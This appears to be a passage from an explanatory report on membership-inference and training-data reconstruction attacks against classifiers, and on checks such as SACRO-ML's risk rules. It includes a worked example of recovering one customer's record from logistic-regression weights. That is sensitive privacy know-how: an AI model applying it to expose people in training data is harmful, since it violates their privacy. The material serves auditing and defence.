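Each pass over the training data lowers the loss on the training records more than on new records. Tan and colleagues showed this with 20 copies of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. They also measured exposure during training for networks that classified shoppers in Purchase-100, classified CIFAR-10 photographs or translated sentences. Their attack used shadow models to set a separate loss threshold for each record.

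The attacker's advantage kept rising with more training, in some cases even after the test error had levelled off. A developer who watches only test accuracy would not notice the increase and might keep training the network.

Early stopping helps only if the developer chooses the stopping point with privacy in mind. When Tan and colleagues stopped each network at its best validation accuracy, as is usual, wider networks were more accurate but also leaked more. They then stopped each network when the attacker's advantage reached a fixed level. Wider networks reached that level after fewer passes over the training data and were more accurate at that point. When the networks were instead stopped at a fixed validation error, the wider ones leaked less. Tan and colleagues suggest that wide networks learn general patterns even faster than they memorise records, so a large network trained briefly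 can beat a small one trained for longer.

They don't claim that this always happens, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone. They also measured the attacker's average advantage, which can be low even when a few people are highly exposed.

A developer's search for accuracy can increase the gap, as experiments on shopping data showed in 2016. Shokri and colleagues trained models on 10,000 shoppers grouped into 100 profiles, using Amazon's service in two configurations, Google's service and their own neural network.

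| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 10 passes, weak penalty | 94.1% | 46.8% | 47.3 points |
| Amazon, 100 passes, penalty 100 times as strong | 100% | 50.4% | 49.6 points |
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 34.3 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 83.0% | 67.0% | 16.0 points |

The second Amazon model was more accurate than the first but had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, despite its stronger penalty. Another setting changed along with the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The neural network predicted new shoppers best, even though it didn't fit a sixth of its training records.

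Precautions against overfitting improved accuracy in the 2026 tests by Jebreel and Sánchez as well. A developer can also use their quick check, the average test loss divided by the average training loss, to decide when to stop training. If the ratio starts to climb while test accuracy stays flat, further passes mostly increase leakage.

### Recovering records from the weights

Someone who has the weights of a logistic regression can sometimes recover a whole record. Take two classes and a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant. When training has finished, no small change to the weights lowers the penalised loss any further. It follows that

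w = (1/λ) · Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is a training record's features, yᵢ its label and p̂ᵢ its predicted probability. The weights are a weighted sum of the training records, in which each record counts in proportion to its remaining error. A customer who cancelled, and to whom the model gives a 99% probability of cancelling, counts only 0.01. If the model gives Ms Novak 40%, she counts 0.6.

Suppose the attacker has the weights, the penalty and every training record except one customer's. Because the penalty doesn't apply to the constant term, the errors y − p̂ add up to zero across all customers. If the other customers' errors add up to −0.6, hers must be 0.6, so she cancelled and the model gave her a 40% probability of cancelling. The attacker then multiplies the weight for years with the insurer by λ and subtracts the sum of each other customer's error times their years. The remainder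 is her error times her years, so if it is 6.0, she had been a customer for 6.0/0.6 = 10 years. If the same calculation for age leaves 34.8, she is 58.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) described this attack in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. They also attacked neural networks, for which no such formula exists, by training a separate network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's weights.

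An attacker rarely has every training record but one, although an insurer's former employee with an old copy of the table might have nearly all of them. If two records are missing, the equation gives only their combined contribution, which many pairs of customers could produce. A churn model with 17 weights can't contain the details of 27,000 people, but a published random forest can contain a great deal about all of its training records.

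Neural networks can store more about their training data. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) recovered training images from the weights of small two-class networks without knowing any of the other records. They relied on a theoretical result that, after long training, a network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one training record. They searched for images that would produce the observed weights, and tended to find those closest to the boundary between the classes because these contribute most to the weights.

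Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the attack in 2023 to networks with more than two classes and to other losses. They found that weight decay made it recover more images, and better copies of them. This may be because a penalty ties the weights to a precise sum over the training records, as in the equation for logistic regression, and the search program needs that relationship. Weight decay can therefore narrow the accuracy gap and still make reconstruction easier for an attacker who has the weights.

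The early attacks worked only on small networks, few training records and low-resolution images. In 2024, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues attacked a setup closer to current practice. Many developers now use a large pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier on those lists. The attack recovers the lists from the small classifier and turns them back into images. It groups thousands of candidate reconstructions to pick out the good ones, so the attacker doesn't need the originals for comparison.

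These attacks on networks used images, in which anyone can recognise a good reconstruction at a glance. A reconstructed row of insurance data can't be checked this way, because a wrong age looks as plausible as the right one. The attacks also require the model's weights, which an insurer that only answers queries doesn't release.

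## How does the training data itself change exposure?

The same attack on the same kind of classifier can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. Truex and colleagues' attack on decision trees guessed membership correctly 60% of the time on the Adult income data and 96% of the time on shopping data with 100 customer profiles. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of classes and to how much the records within a class differ. The number of records and the size of each group also matter. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty attribute exposure to uneven class sizes and shifts between training and test data, but their evidence doesn't support this well.

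### Classes, and the spread within them

Truex and colleagues measured the spread within classes as the standard deviation of features among records with the same label. The attack accuracies are for decision trees.

| Dataset | Spread within classes | Classes | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.143 | 2 | 59.9% |
| MNIST | 0.159 | 10 | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.230 | 10 | 90.4% |
| Purchases-10 | 0.382 | 10 | 82.3% |
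| Purchases-20 | 0.387 | 20 | 89.0% |
| Purchases-50 | 0.387 | 50 | 93.7% |
| Purchases-100 | 0.383 | 100 | 95.7% |

The four shopping datasets have almost the same spread, yet the attack's accuracy rises from 82% to 96% as the number of classes goes from 10 to 100. Truex and colleagues attribute this to how a classifier divides the space of possible records into regions. With more classes, the regions are smaller and fit more tightly around the training records, so any single record is more likely to move a boundary.

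But every sample had 10,000 records, so more classes also meant fewer records in each. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) avoids this problem by keeping 32 training images per class while varying the number of classes. The target was a small classifier on top of a large pretrained image network. On CIFAR-10, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 7.1% with two classes, 11.5% with four and 12.3% with eight. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the rates were 3.9%, 4.7% and 10.3%. Exposure grew even though the eight-class training set was four times as large as the two-class one.

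The experiments in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* support the same conclusion. With about 200 training images per class, the attack was almost always right on CIFAR-100 and much less accurate on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-100 network had ten times as many training images in total.

Classifiers with more classes may reveal more about their training data because their tasks are harder, so they make more mistakes on new records while still fitting their training records. They also return more probabilities, which gives the attacker more information, but this is probably a small part of the effect. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compared attacks that use only the target's highest output, its top three or its top ten, and found that the outputs after the third were usually close to zero and added little.

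The effect of spread is clearest in the two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have the same number of classes and the same sample size but very different attack accuracies. Handwritten sevens look much alike, so adding one hardly changes the classifier, while photographs of dogs vary a lot. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* gives a similar explanation for an attack on MNIST in which only 51.7% of accusations were correct.

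Spread within classes is a poor predictor of exposure across different kinds of data. Purchases-10 has far more spread than CIFAR-10, but decision trees trained on it were less exposed. This is partly because of how spread is measured. A yes-or-no feature that 18% of a class shares has a standard deviation of 0.38, so shopping data scores high almost automatically. The measure also ignores whether the classes overlap. If two classes are widely spread but far apart, a classifier trained without a person's record will still classify it correctly, so adding the record changes little.

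Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a result that seems to show the opposite. Their attacks became less accurate as the entropy of the features rose, meaning as the values became more varied and more evenly distributed. They also found no clear effect from the number of features. However, they used only 14 to 16 features and, for two of their three datasets, drew on 400,000 records. Their default neural networks had a generalisation gap of at most one percentage point. With so few weights per record, changing the number of features can have little effect.

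### More records help typical people most

A larger training set generally reduces each record's influence on the classifier, but some people benefit much more than others. Suppose one person in 10,000 shares a customer's combination of age, policy and payment history. In a table of 1,000 customers, she is almost certainly the only one with that combination. In a table of 27,000, the insurer can expect about three. A customer whose combination occurs once in a million people would almost certainly still be the only one in the larger table.

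The size of a person's group matters in the same way. In *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this by shrinking the automobile class in CIFAR-10. When automobiles made up 10% of the images, like every other class, they were less exposed than the average image. At 5% or less, they were more exposed than average, and the difference grew as the share fell to 1%.

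They found a similar pattern in decision trees trained on Adult, where fewer than a quarter of people belong to the higher-earning class. As the trees grew deeper, members of this class became more exposed than the average person. The largest differences were in a neural network trained on photographs of faces:

| Group | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 70.1% |
| Men | 68.2% |
| Women | 76.9% |
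| White people | 62.8% |
| Racial minorities | 89.9% |

Women appeared in less than a quarter of the training images. A company that measured only the overall figure would have greatly underestimated the risk to people from racial minorities.

### Why an average can hide an exposed group

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out exactly when an attack is possible. Suppose every member has a loss of 0.2, while 90% of non-members have a loss of 0.1 and the rest 1.1. Both groups have an average loss of 0.2, so there is no gap in average loss, but an attacker who sees each example's loss can always tell members from non-members.

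An attack fails only if the whole distribution of what the attacker sees is the same for members and non-members. Let p_in(w) be the probability of seeing an output w for a member and p_out(w) the probability for a non-member. The best possible attacker's advantage (the TPR minus the FPR) is

½ · Σ |p_in(w) − p_out(w)|

where the sum covers every possible output. If the attacker sees only whether the prediction is right or wrong, this equals the size of the generalisation gap. The gap attack is therefore the best that such an attacker can do when the classifier does better on its training records. The formula also applies within a group, so a classifier can have a small difference overall and a large one among a few hundred people.

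Kulynych and colleagues tested this by training 200 copies of each classifier on Adult and on records of Texas hospital patients, and comparing people by recorded race. The attack used a separate loss threshold for each group. The table shows the attacker's advantage across everyone, in percentage points, and whether the differences between groups were significant at the 1% level.

| Classifier | Adult: advantage | Adult: groups differ | Texas: advantage | Texas: groups differ |
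|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.09 | No | 1.39 | No |
| Neural network, 8 neurons | 0.41 | Yes | 2.24 | No (p = 0.011) |
| Neural network, 32 neurons | 1.14 | Yes | 6.62 | Yes |

The network exposed some groups more than others, even though the attack's advantage of 0.41 points means it was right about 50.2% of the time, which most developers would call safe. The more exposed groups in the Adult dataset included the 1,303 people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander and the 353 recorded as "Other". The measured exposure is a minimum, because a single threshold per group is a weak attack.

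In artificial data, Kulynych and colleagues kept one group at 2,500 people and varied the size of another, whose two classes were harder to tell apart. The difference in exposure between the groups grew as the second group shrank. With neural networks, a small difference remained even when the groups were the same size. A group can therefore be more exposed because it is harder to classify, even if it is not a minority.

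Measuring exposure in small groups is also easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher tests one member and one non-member and picks the loss threshold that works best on those two people. If the classifier learned nothing about either person, the member has the lower loss half the time, and some threshold then classifies both people correctly. Otherwise the best threshold gets one of the two right. On average, the attack appears to be right 75% of the time when its true accuracy is 50%. Kulynych and colleagues found this bias with classifiers that ignored their training data. For a group of 50 people, the best threshold gave an apparent advantage of about four points. Shadow models and a threshold set at the average training loss did not have this problem.

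Classifiers that do not overfit can still leak information about a small part of their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia et al., 2025) starts from this observation and looks for defences aimed at those records. Two of its co-authors, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, also wrote the review in which they called membership inference a weak threat in practice. The two views are compatible if the threat is weak for most people and serious for a few.

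### Does a fairer classifier protect small groups?

The evidence is mixed on whether fairness rules, which force a classifier to treat groups alike, reduce exposure. Tonni and colleagues found that classifiers with fairer predictions resisted attacks better. But Chang and Shokri, in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that fairness-aware training increased the privacy risk of the disadvantaged group. A plausible reason is that the classifier has to fit that group's few records more closely to perform equally well on them.

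The results of Kulynych and colleagues suggest that the effect of a fairness rule depends on what it equalises and what the attacker sees. In their artificial data, two fairness rules cut the difference in exposure between groups to about a third when the attacker used the loss. On the Texas data, a rule that equalised predictions between groups produced a significant difference in exposure, while ordinary logistic regression did not.

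Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee, because its limit of e^ε − 1 on the attacker's advantage holds within every group. But it reduced logistic regression's test accuracy on the Texas data from 78.3% to 71.1% at an ε of 10 and to 61.8% at an ε of 1.

### Do imbalance and distribution shift cause exposure?

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty claim that classifiers become vulnerable when classes are uneven or when the data changes between training and testing. They offer a mathematical result, Proposition 1, and a comparison of five datasets.

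The proposition concerns a classifier f trained to minimise its average loss. R_train(f) is its expected loss on the population that the training records came from, and R_test(f) is its expected loss on the population used for testing. The two populations may differ in the shares of the classes, in the features, or in how the features relate to the label. The proposition states that in each of these cases

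|R_test(f) − R_train(f)| > 0

If only the class shares differ, the proof gives

R_test(f) − R_train(f) = Σ [P_test(y) − P_train(y)] · E_y

where the sum covers the classes, P(y) is the share of class y and E_y is the classifier's average loss on people in that class.

The proposition does not depend on memorising records. A rule that predicts "will stay" for everybody contains no information about any customer, and it is wrong only about those who leave. If 10% of customers leave in one population and 20% in another, its error is 10% in the first and 20% in the second, so the proposition holds. But nobody could use the rule to find out whether Ms Novak was in the training data.

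R_train(f) covers the whole population behind the training data, including people whose records the insurer never used. But a footprint is a difference between the training records and other records from the same population, and the proposition does not include that difference.

The proposition also doesn't hold for every classifier. The sum is zero if every class has the same average loss, and the proof describes the difference only as "generally non-zero". The sum is also zero if both populations have the same uneven class proportions, so imbalance alone has no effect in this formula.

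The proposition also cannot explain the measured ratios, because each dataset's training and test records came from the same table. It is more useful as a warning to auditors. An insurer that trains on last year's customers and tests on this year's may get a ratio above 1 simply because customers have changed.

### The ceiling on the ratio

Churn, Contraceptive and Customer have uneven classes and high vulnerability ratios, while Body and Optdigits have even classes and mostly low ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the test accuracy, so high accuracy alone keeps it low.

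At a test accuracy of 97%, the ratio of training to test accuracy cannot exceed 1.03, even if the classifier has memorised every training record. The random forest and XGBoost both had a ratio of 1.03 on Optdigits. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty don't report the accuracies behind the ratios, so 1.03 could mean a small footprint or the largest one that these classifiers could show.

The same limit gives the highest test accuracy consistent with a ratio. The table leaves out Churn, which is measured by average precision.

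| Dataset | Smallest and largest class | Training records | Highest ratio | That classifier's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive | 23% and 43% | about 1,180 | 1.82 (XGBoost) | at most 55% |
| Customer | 29% and 41% | 3,700 to 5,300 | 1.76 (XGBoost) | at most 57% |
| Body | about 25% each | about 10,700 | 1.30 (k-nearest neighbours) | at most 77% |
| Optdigits | about 10% each | about 4,500 | 1.12 (decision tree) | at most 89% |

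The imbalanced datasets were also hard to predict. Their imbalance is slight, as Sadhukhan and Chakraborty note, so it is unlikely to have caused a ratio of 1.82. Optdigits may look safe mainly because digits are easy to tell apart. Body leaves more room for a high ratio, but it has nine times as many training records as Contraceptive, which could explain much of the difference.

Other datasets contradict the claim more directly. The attack on decision trees was right 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has exactly 6,000 images in each class, and 60% of the time on Adult, where class sizes are uneven.

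Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that imbalance can put the rare class at risk without making the whole dataset leak. Tonni and colleagues varied the class balance within three two-class datasets and found that attacks became less accurate as the classes became more even. The automobile experiment also shows that a class with few records is more exposed than one with many.

To separate balance from difficulty, a researcher should change one of them at a time within the same dataset:

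- **Change the balance.** Draw 333 women from each class of Contraceptive, which is all of the smallest class, and compare the result with 999 women drawn in the original proportions. If the two samples leak equally, the imbalance was not the cause. The reverse test is to thin out some of the digits in Optdigits and compare the result with an even sample of the same size.
- **Change the difficulty.** Keep the classes in Optdigits even, but replace the labels of a random 20% of the records with other digits. No classifier could then get more than about 80% of new records right, and one that fits every training record would have a ratio of at least 1.25.

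Both tests should use the gap in percentage points and an attack such as LiRA in addition to the ratio, because the ratio's maximum changes with difficulty.

### Masking the data before training

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty tried two ways of coarsening the data before training, both of which turn each record into a list of zeros and ones:

- **Random-hyperplane hashing** draws random flat boundaries through the space of features and records which side of each boundary a person falls on. With two features, the boundaries are straight lines.
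- **Mean-threshold coding**, which they call Hamming encoding, is the method that shrank the footprint of k-nearest neighbours on the insurance data. It records only whether each feature is at least average (1) or not (0).

In the table of eight invented customers, the average age is 46.5 and the average time with the insurer is about 6.4 years. Mean-threshold coding turns A, B, C and D into (0, 0), and E, F, G and Ms Novak into (1, 1). A decision tree can no longer give Ms Novak her own leaf. She shares one with three customers who stayed, so the tree gives her a 25% probability of cancelling and wrongly predicts that she will stay. It is also wrong about D, so its training accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

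In the experiments, both methods brought the ratios of the five vulnerable classifiers close to 1, with a range of 0.94 to 1.17. To weigh this against the loss of performance, Sadhukhan and Chakraborty define a trade-off index:

index = (ratio before masking / ratio after masking) × (test performance after / test performance before)

The paper treats an index above 1 as a good result. The index was between 0.92 and 1.46 on the three uneven datasets. It was between 0.38 and 0.85 on Body and Optdigits, and the paper concludes that masking is not practical for those two.

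The index makes masking look better on hard datasets than it is. Each ratio is training performance divided by test performance, so the formula simplifies to

index = (training performance before / after) × (test performance after / before)²

A larger drop in training accuracy therefore raises a classifier's index. Suppose masking lowers a classifier's training accuracy from 100% to 40% and its test accuracy from 50% to 40%. The ratio of training to test accuracy falls from 2 to 1, and the index is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If test accuracy instead starts at 97% and also falls by a fifth, to 77.6%, and training accuracy falls from 100% to the same level, the index is only about 0.82.

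Dividing the index by the effect on the ratio shows how much test performance remained. The table gives the results for XGBoost with mean-threshold coding.

| Dataset | Ratio before | Ratio after | Index | Share of test performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 2.11 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 61% |
| Contraceptive | 1.82 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 67% |
| Customer | 1.76 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 79% |
| Body | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.38 | 35% |
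| Optdigits | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 43% |

Masking substantially reduced accuracy on every dataset, including those where the index was above 1. On Contraceptive, XGBoost's test accuracy was at most 55% before masking, so it was at most about 37% afterwards. That is lower than the roughly 43% accuracy of predicting "no method" for every woman. On Optdigits, masking removed more than half of the accuracy, and the ratio rose slightly.

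A ratio near 1 does not show that a classifier is both safe and useful. A classifier that guesses at random also has a ratio of 1, because it does equally badly on training and test records. Masking can lower the ratio by hiding individual people, by destroying information the classifier needs, or both.

A ratio near 1 also doesn't rule out a footprint. If the tree in the example is trained without Ms Novak, it gives her a 0% probability of cancelling instead of 25%. Both trees predict "stay", but an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell them apart. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty didn't attack the masked or the unmasked classifiers, and they leave classifiers that perform equally well on both sets to future research.

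*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* found that different attacks identify different members, partly because they rely on different parts of the classifier's output. A developer who wants to know whether masking works should therefore run several attacks on the masked classifier and compare the results with those from an unmasked classifier of the same accuracy.

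## Can risky settings be recognised before training?

The surest way to learn how much a setting leaks is to attack classifiers trained with it, but this takes a lot of computation. LiRA typically needs 50 to 100 shadow models for each target, and a developer tuning a churn classifier may try hundreds of combinations of settings. With Preen and Smith's rules, developers can mostly rule out the riskiest combinations for decision trees, random forests and XGBoost before training anything. The rules identify settings that leak more than the alternatives on the same data, but they don't predict how much any setting leaks.

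The work is meant for secure research environments, where approved researchers analyse confidential data such as hospital records and staff check everything that leaves. Before a researcher can take a trained classifier out, staff have to judge whether it would reveal information about patients.

### The experiment

Preen and Smith used six tables, each with two classes:

- 1,776 intensive-care patients with respiratory failure
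- 1,177 intensive-care patients with heart failure, some of whom died in hospital
- 583 people from India, 416 of whom had liver disease
- 5,000 artificial records of emergency visits, modelled on data from the English health service
- two public tables called "sick" and "mammography"

They varied the settings that developers most often change, such as tree depth, leaf size and the number of trees. This gave 2,400 combinations for decision trees, 14,400 for random forests and 1,250 for XGBoost. They split each table into three parts, one for training, one for measuring accuracy, and one to supply non-members for the attack. For every combination, they repeated the split ten times and ran LiRA with 100 shadow models on each of the ten resulting classifiers.

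### Do datasets agree on which settings are risky?

To compare two datasets, Preen and Smith ranked all the settings by the attack's AUC on each one and measured how similar the rankings were. Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of settings and asks whether both datasets put the same one on top:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the settings, from least to most risky, are A, B, C on one dataset and A, C, B on another. Two of the three pairs (A and B, A and C) are in the same order on both datasets and one (B and C) is not, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Its value is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is shown in the last column of the table.

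| Classifier | Average τ | Lowest τ | Highest τ | Pairs in the same order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 82% |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 86% |
| XGBoost | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 84% |

The order of risk among settings is largely the same from one table to another, though in the weakest matches about a quarter of the pairs of settings are in the opposite order. For all three classifiers, the closest match was between the respiratory patients and the liver patients.

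The generalisation gap gave a similar ranking of the settings, with a τ of 0.80 against the attack's AUC for XGBoost. A developer who can't run attacks can therefore use the gap to compare settings of one classifier on one table, though it can mislead when comparing different kinds of classifier. Accuracy on new records was a poor guide to risk, with a τ of 0.27.

### The rules

Preen and Smith then turned the ranking into rules. They labelled a combination "high risk" if its attack AUC was in the top fifth for that classifier on the respiratory patients, and trained a small decision tree to predict this label from the settings. The thresholds it found lie between tested values, so a rule of "depth above 7.5" covers depths of 10 and 20. In terms of the tested values, these settings are high risk:

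- **Decision tree.** A depth of 10 or more with a minimum leaf size of 5 or less is almost always high risk. The exception is a tree that tries random thresholds on only some of the features and doesn't split groups of fewer than 20. Two milder combinations are high risk only if the tree searches all features for the best test: a depth of 10 or more with a minimum leaf size of 10, and a depth of 5 with a minimum leaf size of 5 or less.
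- **Random forest.** With 50 or more trees of depth 5 or more, a forest is high risk if each test considers a random selection of features. If each test considers all features, the forest is high risk only if it uses the bootstrap and can split groups of 10 or fewer. With 20 trees, it is high risk if it doesn't use the bootstrap, the depth is 10 or more and the minimum leaf size is 10 or less.
- **XGBoost.** All high-risk combinations have a depth of 5 or more. They also have 15 or more trees and a minimum child weight of 1 or 2, or 5 to 10 trees and a weight of 1, or 75 or more trees and a weight of 4.

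Most of this fits how trees work, since depth and small leaves let a classifier isolate individuals. The test was whether rules from one table would work on the other five.

| Classifier | Share of settings flagged | Accuracy on the other datasets | Flagged settings that were in the top fifth | Top-fifth settings that the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 25% | 91.4% | 68–77% | 86–98% |
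| Random forest | 19% | 95.2% | 80–87% | 87–95% |
| XGBoost | 20% | 94.1% | 76–92% | 78–94% |

Accuracy slightly overstates how well the rules work, because calling every setting "low risk" would already be right 80% of the time. The last two columns are more informative. They show that the rules identify most of the riskiest settings but also raise some false alarms, especially for single trees.

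The rules now run inside SACRO-ML, a free software package for checking classifiers before release. SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.structural_attack* treats a tree without a depth limit as having a depth of 500, so the rules flag the default settings of all three classifiers. They also flag the settings that Sadhukhan and Chakraborty chose for their random forest and XGBoost, and for their decision tree if it kept the default leaf size. In that case, every tree-based classifier in their comparison had risky settings.

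The rules are only a rough guide. Under them, a forest of 20 deep trees with small leaves and no bootstrap, in which every split considers all features, is high risk, but the same forest with 100 trees is not. The trees in such a forest are nearly identical, so adding more can hardly reduce the risk. The difference in rating is probably an accident of fitting simple rules to one table.

A "high risk" setting is also only among the worst for its classifier on a given dataset, and it can still be harmless. On the mammography data, the riskiest decision trees had an attack AUC of only about 0.52. On the respiratory patient data, the riskiest decision trees reached 0.7 to 0.75, XGBoost 0.8 to 0.9, and random forests almost 1.

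### What do safer settings cost?

Avoiding the flagged settings reduced accuracy only slightly. Preen and Smith measured accuracy as the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For decision trees, the most accurate setting was low-risk on every table except the heart-failure table, where avoiding the flagged settings lowered the AUC by only 0.0011. For random forests on the "sick" table, avoiding them lowered the classifier's best AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

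It therefore makes sense to remove flagged combinations from the search before tuning starts. Preen and Smith suggest that researchers who want to release a classifier with high-risk settings should first have to show that they need those settings.

### Cheap checks on a trained classifier

A depth limit of 20 doesn't mean that a tree reaches a depth of 20, so the settings give only a rough idea of the finished classifier. Preen and Smith therefore adapted three checks that statisticians already use for tables and regressions. They need the classifier and its training data but no shadow models:

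- **Spare degrees of freedom.** The number of training records should exceed the number of values the classifier has learned by at least 10. SACRO-ML counts two values for each test in a tree (the feature and the threshold) and, with two classes, one for each leaf.
- **Smallest group.** Each group of people who get the same output, such as those in one leaf of a tree, must have a minimum size.
- **Class disclosure.** No class should be missing or very rare within a group.

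The fully grown tree for the eight invented customers, with its one-person leaves, fails all three. It has three tests and four leaves, so it has learned ten values from eight records.

Preen and Smith combined the three checks into one flag, which they raised only if a classifier failed all of them. The flag used a version of the third check that ignores missing classes and looks for small counts above zero. They compared the flag with LiRA's results for 73,610 combinations of dataset, classifier and settings. Depending on how they measured the attack's success, 93% to 99% of the flagged classifiers were vulnerable, but the flag caught only 46% to 51% of the vulnerable ones.

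Any result above zero counted as "vulnerable", which is a low bar. Random guessing also gives a TPR of about 1% at an FPR of 1%, so the 93% to 99% overstates how reliable the flag is.

A failed check points to a specific weakness, such as a leaf with one person in it. Passing shows only that a classifier lacks these weaknesses, and it may still leak in other ways. Preen and Smith compare a pass to the "not proven" verdict in some legal systems.

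Sadhukhan and Chakraborty's classifiers, trained on data from about 27,100 insurance customers, show how much a single check can miss. The table gives the results of the first check for each classifier, using the largest number of values it could have learned.

| Classifier | Learned values, at most | Spare degrees of freedom | Vulnerability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17 | Enough | 0.93 |
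| AdaBoost | 200 | Enough | 0.97 |
| Shallow neural network | 289 | Enough | 1.02 |
| Decision tree | 3,070 | Enough | 1.48 |
| Deep neural network | 14,585 | Enough | 2.43 |
| XGBoost | 19,099 | Enough | 2.11 |
| Random forest | 307,000 | Possibly too few | 1.37 |

Only the forest can fail, and it has the lowest ratio of the four classifiers with a clear gap. The deep network and XGBoost have the two highest ratios and pass easily.

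The minimum of 10 spare records is also a weak standard for regression. A linear regression with 1,000 weights and 1,010 records meets it, but the average leverage is 0.99, so the model reproduces nearly every training value. A limit on the number of weights per record would work better.

### How many attacks beat chance?

Preen and Smith also tested how often LiRA's success could have been luck. They calculated how likely an attacker who picked people at random would be to find as many members with the same number of false accusations. Of about 73,600 combinations, LiRA's TPR was significantly better than chance at the 95% level in only 451 at an FPR of 1%, and in 97 at an FPR of 0.1%.

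Small tables explain part of this. Splitting the 583 people in the liver data into three equal parts gives about 194 members and 194 non-members. An FPR of 0.1% then allows 0.2 false accusations, so in practice none. A random attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of naming four members before the first mistake and a 1 in 32 chance of naming five. An attack therefore needs at least five correct accusations in a row to be significant. An attack that exposed four patients with certainty, about 2% of the members, would not be significant.

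The two counts are hard to interpret, though. If every attack had been guesswork, up to about 3,700 of them could still have come out significant at the 95% level. But luck can't explain the riskiest forests, which reached an attack AUC close to 1 on three of the tables, with hundreds of patients. The published formula also adds probabilities from draws of different sizes, so its result can exceed 1 and isn't a valid probability. The counts of 451 and 97 are therefore weak evidence that the other classifiers are safe.

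Preen and Smith got very different results when they compared the share of members among the records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members with the share among those it ranked as least likely. With the top and bottom 1% or 2%, the difference was almost always significant. With 0.1%, it was significant in more than 55% of the unflagged classifiers and in 90% of the flagged ones. The attack therefore did reveal something about membership in most cases, although part of its success may have come from recognising non-members.

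An auditor with a few hundred records should use AUC or a comparison of this kind, and shouldn't read much into the TPR at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The ranking of settings is based on AUC, so the problems with the significance test don't affect it.

### Would the rules hold for many classes?

Preen and Smith used only two-class tables, because more classes are known to increase exposure. Their ranking of settings by risk may well hold with more classes, since boosted trees on the shopping data with 100 classes also leaked more as their depth rose from 3 to 7. But the label "low risk" would be misleading there, because the XGBoost rules never flag a depth of 3, and at that depth the attacks on the shopping data already had an AUC of about 0.94.

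Avoiding deep trees would also reduce accuracy more. A single tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so it can't predict 100 different classes. The rules never flag a single tree with a minimum leaf size of 20, however deep it is, so a developer could use one. But leaves that large can group small classes with larger ones, so that the tree never predicts the small classes.

### Is there anything similar for neural networks?

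No such rules exist for neural networks yet, but Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for signs of risk in the weights of trained networks. They trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 features and ten classes. The networks differed in depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They attacked each one using LiRA with 64 shadow models.

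The most useful sign was a layer's stable rank, which estimates how many independent directions its weights use. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the stable rank is the sum of the squared stretches divided by the largest squared stretch. It is close to 1 if one direction dominates and 100 if a hundred directions count equally. The table shows Spearman rank correlations instead of Kendall's, which also run from −1 to 1 but use a different formula.

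| | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank and attack AUC | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Generalisation gap and attack AUC | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy on new records and attack AUC | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Stable rank and TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalisation gap and TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank mostly reflects the size of the network, which a developer knows before training. Unlike the trees, the more accurate networks also revealed more about their training data, so a developer can't expect to remove the risky ones with almost no loss of accuracy.

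Neither measure predicts the TPR at a low FPR well. The best combination of a weight-based measure and the gap explained 82% of the variation in attack AUC on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert, but only 19% and 16% of the variation in the logarithm of the TPR. All these figures are provisional, because they come from 44 networks per dataset and were not tested on new ones.

### What secure research environments do

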